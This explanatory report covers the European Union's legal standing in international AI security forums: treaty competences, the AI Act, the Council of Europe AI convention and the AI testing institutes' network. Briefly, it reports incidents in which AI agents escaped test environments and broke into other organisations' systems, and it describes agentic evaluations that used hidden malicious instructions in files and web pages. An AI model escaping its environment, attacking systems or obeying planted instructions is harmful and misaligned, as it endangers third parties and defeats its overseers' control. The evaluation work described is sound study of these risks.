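# The European Union's role and seat in international AI security cooperation

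## Who may speak for Europe on security

Governments cooperate internationally on AI security to protect states and societies from AI that people misuse, steal or attack, or that escapes its operators' control. This work covers military uses, chip supply and model testing. Most of it began after the United Kingdom held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It now takes place through later summits, a network of testing institutes, the G7, the United Nations, talks on military AI, and newer groupings such as Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Much of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

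The European Union, which has 27 member states, takes part in some of these forums as a body. In others only its member states take part, and it is absent altogether from a few.

When governments meet about dangerous AI, a European commissioner, the president of the European Council, the Union's foreign policy chief or a technical official from the Commission's AI Office may represent the European Union. Sometimes the Union has no seat, and a French or German minister speaks for France or Germany alone. This variation has much more to do with law than with protocol, since each of these people can commit the Union to different things, and some cannot commit it to anything.

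### Who decides what

The European Commission is the Union's executive. It proposes EU laws, enforces many of them, and represents the Union abroad except on foreign and security policy. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models and sends officials to international testing work, is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Under Article 3(47) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission (reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Office therefore has no diplomatic powers beyond the Commission's.

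The Council decides what the Union wants from other countries. It consists of ministers from the 27 governments, who attend according to the subject, with telecoms ministers handling much AI business and foreign ministers handling security policy. COREPER, a committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, prepares the Council's decisions. Heads of state or government meet separately as the European Council. They pass no laws, but they set the strategic guidelines that foreign ministers follow in planning the Union's external action. The European Council's president represents the Union at leaders' level on foreign and security policy.

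At ministers' level, the High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy speaks for the Union on security. The High Representative chairs the foreign ministers' meetings, is a vice-president of the Commission, and runs the Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service. The High Representative can propose and carry out policy but cannot adopt it alone.

The member states keep every power they have not given to the EU. They also control the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, which hold many of the secrets that a security forum exists to exchange.

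### What the treaties allow

Two treaties divide "competence", the legal power to act on a subject, between the European Union and its member states. Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the Union's basic treaty, the states keep any competence they have not conferred on the Union. The article's second paragraph adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". A European commissioner therefore cannot offer another government the findings of the French or Polish secret services, or promise how those services will behave.

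Article 24 of the same treaty still gives the Union a role in security, because the common foreign and security policy covers "all questions relating to the Union's security". The European Council and the Council decide "acting unanimously, except where the Treaties provide otherwise", so on most questions a single government can block a common position. The Union cannot legislate in this field, and the European Union's *Common Provisions* on foreign and security policy give the Court of Justice almost no jurisdiction over it. The High Representative and the member states carry out the policy. "The Union's security" and "national security" overlap, and neither article defines the boundary between them.

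Outside foreign policy, the Union's external powers derive from its internal ones. In March 1971 the Court of Justice held that the European Community, the Union's forerunner, could make treaties in a field where it had adopted common rules, and that its member states could no longer make their own treaties affecting those rules. The doctrine is now set out in two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one on when the Union may make a treaty and the other on when only the Union may do so.

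Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Union may conclude an international agreement where the treaties or a binding EU act provide for one, where one is necessary to achieve a treaty objective within the Union's policies, or where one is likely to affect common rules. The agreement binds both the Union and its member states. Article 3(2) determines when the Union alone may conclude an agreement (European Union, 2016). Of its three tests, the one that matters most for AI gives the Union exclusive power to conclude an agreement "in so far as its conclusion may affect common rules or alter their scope".

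A treaty requiring developers to test frontier models before selling them would concern the single market. This is a shared competence under Article 4 of the TFEU, so member states may act only where the Union has not. Parliament and Council have already passed the AI Act, largely under their power over the single market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) on the Council of Europe's AI convention describes the Act as a law that "fully harmonises" its subject. The more complete the Union's internal rules, the more easily an outside agreement affects them, and the stronger the case that only the Union may sign. An agreement to share intelligence about a hostile state's AI programme would not affect those rules, and governments remain free to make one among themselves.

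Most real proposals would mix the two, and the member states have taken care not to concede the point in advance, so there is no fixed rule on who negotiates on AI. When the Council authorised signature of that convention, it wrote into its decision (reproduced by EU Monitor) that the division of powers over any future AI agreement needs a fresh assessment "in light of the specific features of each such instrument". It also called for both the Union and its member states to keep a direct and active role.

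The procedure for making a treaty is more settled. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission recommends opening talks, or the High Representative does so if the agreement is wholly or mainly about foreign and security policy. The Council then authorises the negotiations, which gives the negotiator a mandate, and may add written directives. After the talks, the Council decides whether to sign the agreement and then whether to conclude it, which makes it binding on the Union. These decisions usually need a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, but agreements on foreign and security policy need unanimity. The European Parliament must also consent if the agreement covers a subject on which it makes law jointly with the Council.

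All of this is subject to the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) TEU, under which the Union and its member states must "in full mutual respect, assist each other". The Court of Justice can enforce this duty. In *Commission v Sweden* (2010), it found that Sweden had broken the duty by proposing on its own to add a chemical to an international list of pollutants, when the Union already had a common strategy of not proposing that chemical for the time being. Sweden was entitled to take part in that forum, but not to undercut the common strategy. The same reasoning would apply to a member state that broke away from an agreed Union position in talks on rules for AI models. It applies much less to intelligence matters, where there is often no common strategy.

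### Signing a text that binds nobody

Few of the texts that governments have signed on AI security are treaties. Most are non-binding declarations, statements of intent and memoranda that express political intentions. Article 218 does not apply to them, and the EU treaties set out no other procedure. The Commission once thought it could sign them on its own authority.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided otherwise in *Council v Commission* (2016), a case about Swiss payments rather than technology. Switzerland, which has access to the EU's single market, had agreed in a 2006 memorandum to help fund development in the Union's newer members. When Croatia was about to join, the Council invited the Commission to discuss a further payment with the Swiss. The talks produced a short, expressly non-binding addendum that provided 45 million Swiss francs for Croatia over five years.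 In October 2013 the Commission itself approved the text and authorised two of its members to sign for the Union. Governments objected twice in the Council's working party, but the two commissioners signed on 7 November. The Council then went to court, with ten member states intervening on its side.

The judges held that the Commission needed the Council's approval to sign the text negotiated with Switzerland, even if it matched the negotiating mandate perfectly. They reasoned that deciding to sign is itself policy-making, because someone has to weigh whether the finished text still serves the Union's interests, and nobody can know its content when talks begin. The Commission had a respectable argument that signing was only external representation, which Article 17 TEU assigns to it. The Council had already set the policy when it asked for the talks, the result matched that policy, and nobody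 objected to the substance. The judges annulled the Commission's decision to sign but kept its effects in place until it was replaced, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

In the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), a note to COREPER two months later, the Council's lawyers concluded that the Council must authorise every such instrument twice, before negotiations open and again before signature. The rule would apply to texts with one country or with many, to the High Representative as well as the Commission, and whether the text names the Union as its author or only "a particular institution or service". If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot avoid needing the Council's authorisation by having the AI Office sign a memorandum in its own name with a foreign testing institute.

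They were the winning side's lawyers, and in places they went further than the judges. The Court referred to "a non-binding agreement such as the agreement at issue" and added that the sum and duration of the Swiss payment were essential matters of policy. The case did not concern the opening of talks, which the Council had approved. A technical protocol on how two laboratories run the same test involves no money and may involve no policy, so the Commission could argue that it belongs to the executive functions that Article 17 leaves to the Commission. The judgment does not rule that argument out, but it gives the Commission little reason to risk making it on anything politically sensitive.

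The institutions have made the two steps routine. Their most senior officials agreed on working arrangements in December 2017, which went to COREPER in the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017). The timing can be tight, as it was for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission asked on 8 May for permission to sign a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a statement of intent on AI safety science. The hosts had revealed late that they wanted signatures, so the Commission merged the two steps into one. National delegations commented on the drafts, revised versions followed on 13 May, and the item was on the telecoms ministers' agenda for 21 May, the day the summit opened. The proposed approval allowed last-minute changes that did not "affect the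 substance and intent of the EU positions".

That margin makes the procedure workable, and it is narrow. A Commission negotiator can accept a new adjective at the summit, but a new commitment, such as sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests, would in principle have to go back to 27 governments. For the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the second step came six days before the meeting, when the secretariat circulated the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), with placeholders still in the list of endorsing countries.

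The Union can sign political texts on security as long as the member governments approve. In the autumn of 2025, for example, COREPER prepared the authorisation to sign a Security and Defence Partnership with Iceland as a non-binding instrument, according to minutes from the Council of the EU (2025).

### What the AI Act covers and leaves out

The AI Act matters to diplomacy because it determines where the Union has common rules, and therefore where it has the strongest claim to speak for Europe on its own. It applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The most capable of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, public security or society as a whole. Their providers have extra duties to assess and reduce this risk.

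Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the member states' competences over national security untouched and excludes AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A system built only for an army is therefore outside the Act. Because of the word "exclusively", a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public remains covered even if an army also buys it, although a military system that the army builds on the model may be excluded.

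Within the Union, only the Commission supervises the AI models themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates this exclusive competence. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that independent experts may carry out the evaluation, with access to source code. The strongest measure is removal from the market. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, who told reporters on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

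The Commission began to use the lighter powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. The requests followed a series of incidents that summer. In July, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had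 broken into the systems of three organisations while being tested.

The July 2026 amendments mainly changed the rules for AI systems, the applications built on models. The AI Office alone now supervises systems whose maker, or another firm in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. It likewise supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, seal rooms and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. National authorities still supervise the sensitive exceptions, including systems for critical infrastructure and certain systems used by police forces, border agencies and courts.

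Two limits make these powers less useful in a security forum. Information that the AI Office collects under its new powers over systems can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which leaves little room to share it with a defence ministry or a friendly government. The second, older limit is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. If an American company keeps its most dangerous model in the laboratory, or sells it everywhere except Europe, the Commission's legal authority over it is weak, however much the model may threaten Europeans. Both of the summer's incidents happened during tests, so the Commission's authority over them may depend on whether the models concerned were already on sale.

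### One model under three descriptions

If a company releases a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, a bank can use it to repair its systems, a criminal can use it to break into them, and an intelligence service can use it to break into a foreign ministry's systems.

The Commission regulates the model as a product on the EU market. Recital 110 of the AI Act lists the discovery of software vulnerabilities among the capabilities that can create systemic risk, so its AI Office can ask the provider how it tested for this, run its own evaluation of the model, and demand safeguards. The Commission is the natural choice to represent Europe in a forum that compares such tests or agrees on common ones, though it needs the Council's approval before it signs anything.

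When the same model is treated as a cyber risk, no single body in Europe is responsible for it. EU law sets security standards for the software under attack, chiefly through the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers products with digital elements. National authorities enforce most of those rules, and national response teams handle break-ins with support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Once an attack threatens the power grid or the working of the state, the government concerned can treat it as a matter of national security, which Article 4(2) leaves to that government. Meanwhile, the Commission may be questioning the model's provider about the same incident.

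Member states have almost all the authority over the use of an AI model as a weapon. Their armed forces and intelligence services decide whether to use it, and the AI Act does not cover systems they use only for that purpose. The High Representative can present a common EU position on such uses only after the foreign ministers agree on it unanimously. Trade is a partial exception because Article 3(1) TFEU gives the Union exclusive power over it. EU law therefore governs the export of sensitive technology, although national authorities issue the licences.

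An ally that wanted to warn Europe about this model would thus have to call the Commission about the provider, the national cyber agencies about the flaws, and the defence ministries or intelligence services about hostile use. Who attends a meeting also depends partly on its label, which is usually chosen by the host, who is often not European. If the host announces a session on the science of AI testing, the Commission has a reason to attend. If the host calls the same session a national security briefing, member states have a legal ground for coming without the Commission.

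### Kinds of seat

What a representative can do in a forum depends on the kind of seat they hold. A member takes part in the forum's decisions, by vote or by consensus. For a treaty, this means being a party, as the Union became when it ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. Many treaties and organisations admit only states, and the law journal article *EU External Relations* (2015) points out that such a rule can shut the Union out even where it has exclusive competence. The Union must then act through its member states, which sit in their own names and are supposed to defend the common interest.

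A signatory to a political declaration may have a seat only until the meeting ends, with no secretariat to write to and no vote on what comes next. The Union often signs alongside its own members. Digital Policy Alert lists it with France and Germany among the signatories of the Seoul Declaration. Most of the 27 member states were not at that meeting, and the Union's signature was the only one they had any part in, though outsiders sometimes count such joint signing as Europe speaking twice.

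Observers may attend meetings and sometimes speak, but they take no part in decisions. The European Union is an observer in the United Nations General Assembly, with some extra rights to speak and make proposals. A guest has a weaker position because the host need not invite it again. Neither observers nor guests have to sign anything, so the Council's two-step approval is needed only when the EU is asked to sign a text.

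## The Council of Europe's AI treaty and its exemption for national security

The European Union's firmest legal seat on AI is in a human rights treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. In May 2026 the EU became the first to ratify it, acting in its own name and without its member states. The convention excludes national defence and lets each government exempt its national security work.

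The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg organisation of 46 countries, founded in 1949 to promote democracy, human rights and the rule of law, according to Brown (2024), in *New Council of Europe framework convention on Artificial Intelligence and human rights*. It is not an EU institution, though all 27 EU states belong to it, alongside 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Union itself is not a member and has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, where the 46 governments take the organisation's decisions.

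### From mandate to ratification

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had called for a binding AI treaty, possibly open to non-member countries. In June 2022 the Committee of Ministers told a specialist committee to write one quickly. The chair's first version, the "zero draft", would have allowed the EU to join. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) followed on 18 August.

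The zero draft covered national security, which the proposed AI Act did not. After the governments commented, the Czech presidency of the Council of the European Union wrote two versions of the mandate, both printed in the Council's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Under Option A, the Union would accept that the convention covered national security. This version described national security as each member state's sole responsibility and allowed for talks that fell partly within the Union's powers and partly within the states'. Option B omitted the mention of divided powers, and under it the Commission would try to get national security removed so that the convention's scope matched the AI Act's.

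Both versions let the Commission negotiate only on matters within the Union's exclusive competence. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission called this limit legally incorrect because other Union powers might come up in the talks. It also objected to an addition in Article 3 about partly shared subjects, which had appeared only in Option A. The addition suggests that the governments chose to keep a place for themselves in the talks, regardless of the scope they told the Commission to seek. They adopted the mandate on 21 November 2022.

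The Commission then negotiated for the Union, with officials from the EU's fundamental rights agency and its data protection supervisor in the delegation. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 11 states from outside the Council of Europe also took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

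The Council of the European Union's vote on signing the treaty ended on 28 August 2024, eight days before the ceremony. Its *End of written procedure* (2024) records 24 governments in favour and three abstentions, with statements of concern from France and Portugal. The Commission also objected, citing an April 2024 judgment to argue that arranging the signature of treaties outside foreign policy is its prerogative and that the Council had no right to dictate how it should sign. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, represented the Union at the ceremony in Vilnius on 5 September, according to the EEAS's *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024).

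The Union took another 20 months to conclude the convention. The Commission proposed doing so in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Council of the EU approved the convention on 21 April, and the Union ratified it on 15 May at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

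### A treaty that is not yet in force

The convention is not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. On 23 October 2026, the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the Union. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

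The Union's decision to join the treaty without its member states makes the threshold harder to reach. The Union is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification cannot count towards the three required from members. Its member states do belong but are not joining the treaty, so the three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

Governments have had little reason to ratify quickly. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", a formally binding treaty that so far works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting rights-based AI rules before it has to change any of its own. Under the general law of treaties, its one duty after signing is to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratifying may require a vote in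 parliament or new legislation. It would also bring closer the first meeting of the Conference of the Parties, which is to interpret the convention and follow how governments apply it. The Union has full membership in the Conference, which has not yet met.

### One party for 27 countries

The Union claimed the power to join the convention alone because the convention covers much the same ground as EU law. It relied on Article 3(2) TFEU, which applies to agreements that may affect the Union's common rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) cites the AI Act and EU laws on data protection, discrimination, political advertising and defective products, and concludes that "only the Union should become a party".

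The convention's own terms would allow France and Poland to join. It is open to all Council of Europe members (Council of Europe, 2024), and Article 27 provides for parties that belong to the EU, which must apply EU rules among themselves. The obstacle is EU law, which member states interpret differently. Portugal argued in 2024 that the EU and its member states shared the powers involved, particularly over subjects that the AI Act leaves out, and that Article 3(2) TFEU did not cover them.

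The convention also has no rule on how to count the Union's votes. It leaves procedure to the Conference of the Parties, which must adopt its own rules by consensus within 12 months of entry into force. The Union will ask for 27 votes, one for each member state. Consensus here means the absence of sustained objection, so any other party could block the request. That party could cite the explanatory report, which promises "equal participation of all Parties" in decisions.

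An earlier draft, published on 18 December 2023, contained a voting clause proposed by the Council of Europe's secretariat (Council of Europe, 2023). It would have given the Union as many votes as it had member states that were parties to the treaty. The Union and its members could not both have voted on the same matter. If the Union had joined without any of its member states, it would have had no votes. The negotiators dropped the clause, so the Union avoided that result but was left to negotiate its votes later.

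The 2026 decision says that if that bargaining fails, the Commission should propose allowing member states to join the treaty alongside the Union. France had pressed for this promise in 2024 and warned that it would otherwise examine "all appropriate steps forward". The Commission said at the time only that it would "consider other appropriate courses of action" and would keep its right to decide what to propose. The 2026 wording is closer to the French position, but it appears in a recital, which explains a decision and does not by itself impose a duty.

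The number of votes matters less than this quarrel suggests, because the Union needs only one to block an amendment or the entry of a country that did not help negotiate the convention. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, and such a country can join only if all the parties consent. The conference's recommendations on what the convention means are not binding, although the explanatory report expects parties to take them into account in good faith. Votes would count most on these recommendations, since a series of them could gradually settle how strictly governments have to read a vague text. Each member state may send one person to those discussions with the Union's delegation, and the Council is to be involved in forming every position that the Commission takes.

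### What the treaty leaves out

Defence is the simplest exclusion. Article 3(4) puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention without any conditions.

The exemption for national security is looser. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may choose to. Exempt activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it can cover a company working for an intelligence service. The convention still covers ordinary policing when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems, which have both security and civilian uses, when they are used for civilian purposes.

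The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As an exception to this exclusion, Article 25 requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", useful information on AI's effects on those three interests, including risks that have come up in research. A government that learned of a dangerous result in a company's frontier-model research could therefore have a reason to tell the others. This is the closest the convention comes to a warning system, but "as appropriate" lets each government decide what to send.

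Each party must also address the risks that private companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The Union has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act. Norway also chose to apply the principles, but Ukraine did not. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, which cover most private-sector activity, to limit what the convention can achieve. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, published in The Loop, concludes from the security exemption and the "get-out clause" for companies that later efforts at the United Nations may produce no binding treaty.

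### Did removing security give the Union its seat?

The Union may have been able to take a full seat because the negotiators had exempted national security from the convention. The law partly supports this explanation. The Union's claim to join alone is based on the overlap between the convention and EU rules, and no EU rules govern how the member states' secret services use AI. A convention that placed detailed duties on those services would have gone well beyond that overlap. The 2026 decision also links the convention's exemption to the AI Act's and to the EU treaty article that reserves national security to the member states.

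Removing national security from the convention helps to explain why the Union sits alone, without its member states, but much less why it has a seat at all. In November 2022, when the draft still covered national security, the Commission already thought that the whole convention might fall within the Union's exclusive competence. If the Commission had been wrong, the likely result would have been a "mixed" agreement, which the Union and its member states join together, as they did with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Option A's wording allowed for that.

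Portugal pointed out that the national security exclusion "is not total", because exempt activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The Conference of the Parties could well discuss whether a government's use of AI for surveillance meets that condition. The Council of the EU has instructed the Commission to refrain "from discussing or taking any position" on national security there. The member states have the power to speak about their own security services, but they will not be parties. If the subject comes up, nobody will be entitled to use the EU's full seat to discuss it.

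A rival explanation is that the exemption came from other governments in the negotiations, not from EU law. The successive drafts give this some support. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) had no security exemption in its article on scope. A separate passage allowed governments only those exceptions to certain principles that their domestic law and international obligations already permitted. By December there were four competing proposals for an exemption, and none used the AI Act's test of whether a system serves "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. Two of them expressly mentioned foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. The final wording is closest to one of those two, but omits the reference to intelligence and the word "essential", which had limited the exemption to essential security interests. If the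 EU had been writing its own law into the convention, the AI Act's test would have been the obvious wording to use.

The drafts do not name the governments behind the proposals, so they cannot show that Washington, London or anyone else insisted on the exemption. The pressure could also have come from inside the Union. Option B shows that removing security was a serious possibility in Brussels a year before the exemption appeared in the draft, and French and German intelligence services have their own reasons to avoid international scrutiny, regardless of the AI Act. Most plausibly, governments inside and outside the Union wanted the exemption, and the Union then used it to argue that it could join alone.

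According to the explanatory report, the drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's own statute, which has always placed national defence outside the organisation's remit. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also stresses that the choice of organisation shaped the treaty's scope. A Council of Europe convention would therefore have excluded defence even if the EU had never asked to join.

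## The international network of AI testing institutes

The Union's other full seat is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The network makes no law. Its members are government bodies that test advanced AI, and they compare how they carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The Commission's AI Office represents the Union, and France has its own seat.

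### Two EU seats among ten

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science, one of three texts the Commission asked the member states to let it sign in May 2024. Ten institutes and government offices launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists those of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

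The members call themselves "technical organisations" and set four priorities: advancing research on the risks of advanced AI, building common testing practices, developing shared ways of interpreting results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part. They qualify their offers to share results and tools with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The mission statement has no voting rules and does not oblige members to share results. Full membership therefore gives the Union an equal place in the work but few decisions to vote on.

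The member states can probably accept the EU's seat easily, because a joint paper on test methods gives governments little to object to, even if the Council has to approve what the AI Office signs. A standing promise to share dangerous results would be much harder to present as technical work.

The lack of votes also helps to explain why the Commission and France can both hold seats without the quarrel over voting that the Council of Europe's convention caused. The Network's mission statement has no clause on who speaks for Europe. The Commission and France each send their own staff and contribute to joint tests in their own names. In December 2024 France was the only EU member state with a seat, according to ActuIA, so the other 26 took part only through the AI Office.

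France joined the Network before it had opened an institute. It inaugurated INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025), the French metrology and testing laboratory. INESIA's four members are LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms. According to Campus France, the government created no new legal structure for INESIA and wanted it to let France "play a full role" in the Network.

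INESIA has a national security remit, which the AI Office lacks. The French secretariat-general for defence and national security leads the institute together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA can therefore study whether a model threatens the French state, whereas the AI Office studies models as products on the EU market. INESIA also has some experienced testers. One member, LNE, had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by early 2025.

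INESIA cannot order a company to do anything, and France plans to give its national share of AI Act enforcement to other authorities. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, the enterprise and consumer protection directorates would coordinate those authorities, with technical help from ANSSI and PEReN. This would only partly separate testing from enforcement, because the enterprise directorate would be involved in both.

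### What the AI Office has contributed

The AI Office's first contribution was a joint statement on risk assessment, which it coordinated with the United Kingdom for the San Francisco launch. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the statement says that risk assessments should produce findings people can act on, be transparent and reproducible, cover a comprehensive range of risks, involve many stakeholders, and continue over time. Governments can endorse these principles without agreeing on how dangerous a model must be to justify intervention.

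The Network has also published reports on three joint testing exercises. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) works out each member's role from the published reports. For the second exercise, it finds only that the AI Office commented on the discussions and the cybersecurity analysis, and it rates the evidence even for that as weak.

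The Office did more in the third exercise, published in July 2025. The exercise tested AI agents, programs that plan and use software tools to complete multi-step tasks. The Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The exercise's report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), names Britain and Australia as the other two. The United States did not take part, although the testers used an American version of one of the test sets.

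Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The three institutes tested two openly released models, identified in the report only as E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and InterCode has 79 that proved much easier. In the standard set-up, an agent had ten attempts at each puzzle and could run commands and Python code. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see how much each change affected the scores.

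The choice of puzzle set greatly affected how many puzzles the agents solved, while most test settings had little effect. With the standard instructions, Model E solved about two-thirds of the InterCode puzzles and a tenth of the Cybench ones, and Model F solved 57% and 8%. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used up the smaller budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. When the testers removed the Python tool, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. These findings are useful to a regulator because a company that disputes a bad test result may well start by challenging the settings.

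The results may not apply to the largest closed models, because the tests covered only two open ones. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The report is also inconsistent about which model did worse at high temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). It names Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the summary of findings.

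Singapore led the other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave the agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. French was the only official EU language besides English, and France's institute handled it. Some tasks asked for plainly harmful acts. Others were harmless requests involving a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, or requests so vague that an agent could send private data to the wrong person.

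The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller passed about 23%. Some pass rates reached about 99% in the previous exercise, which tested conversation. Seah and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, though the two exercises used different models and tasks. Not every failure reflects dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or mishandling its tools. The models did not perform consistently better in English than in the other languages.

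The exercise also tested whether AI models can grade other models. Two judge models disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Each model was run only once in each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

France's institute shaped this exercise more than the AI Office did. It contributed a set of tasks, rewrote the instructions for the judge models, and ran the tests on a further model. Adan and colleagues credit France with designing parts of two of the three exercises, and the AI Office with designing no part of any. They use the Office as their example of "execution without design", meaning it ran tests others had designed. This could understate the Office's role, because the published reports may describe the lead institutes'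 work more fully than other members'. Still, the Office had four named contributors to the third exercise, compared with an estimated 11 from Britain, 12 from Singapore and 14 from Australia.

The exercise gave the AI Office practice and contacts among foreign testers. It gave no warning about any particular model, because it was meant mainly to improve testing methods and the report does not name the models. Adan and colleagues had found no further joint exercise by October 2026.

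### From safety to measurement

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name. They also shifted its mandate towards rigorous and comparable ways of measuring AI's capabilities and risks, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom became coordinator, a role in which it supports cooperation among the members and helps to guide their work on shared methods. It had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on national security, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*.

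The members want different things from this work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of building trust in AI and unlocking its benefits "for everyone". The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The narrower mandate may have helped keep the United States in the Network after it sat out the third exercise, but it also makes the Network less suited to discussing what to do about a dangerous model.

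The Network published a preliminary list of agreed testing practices in February 2026. Its first full guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It tells them to define exactly what they want to measure and to check that the test measures it. They should avoid tests so easy that all the leading models get similar scores, and tests whose answers a model may have seen in training. They should also try different prompts and settings to bring out the model's best performance, since they can otherwise miss a dangerous ability. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample, because graders disagreed in the third exercise.

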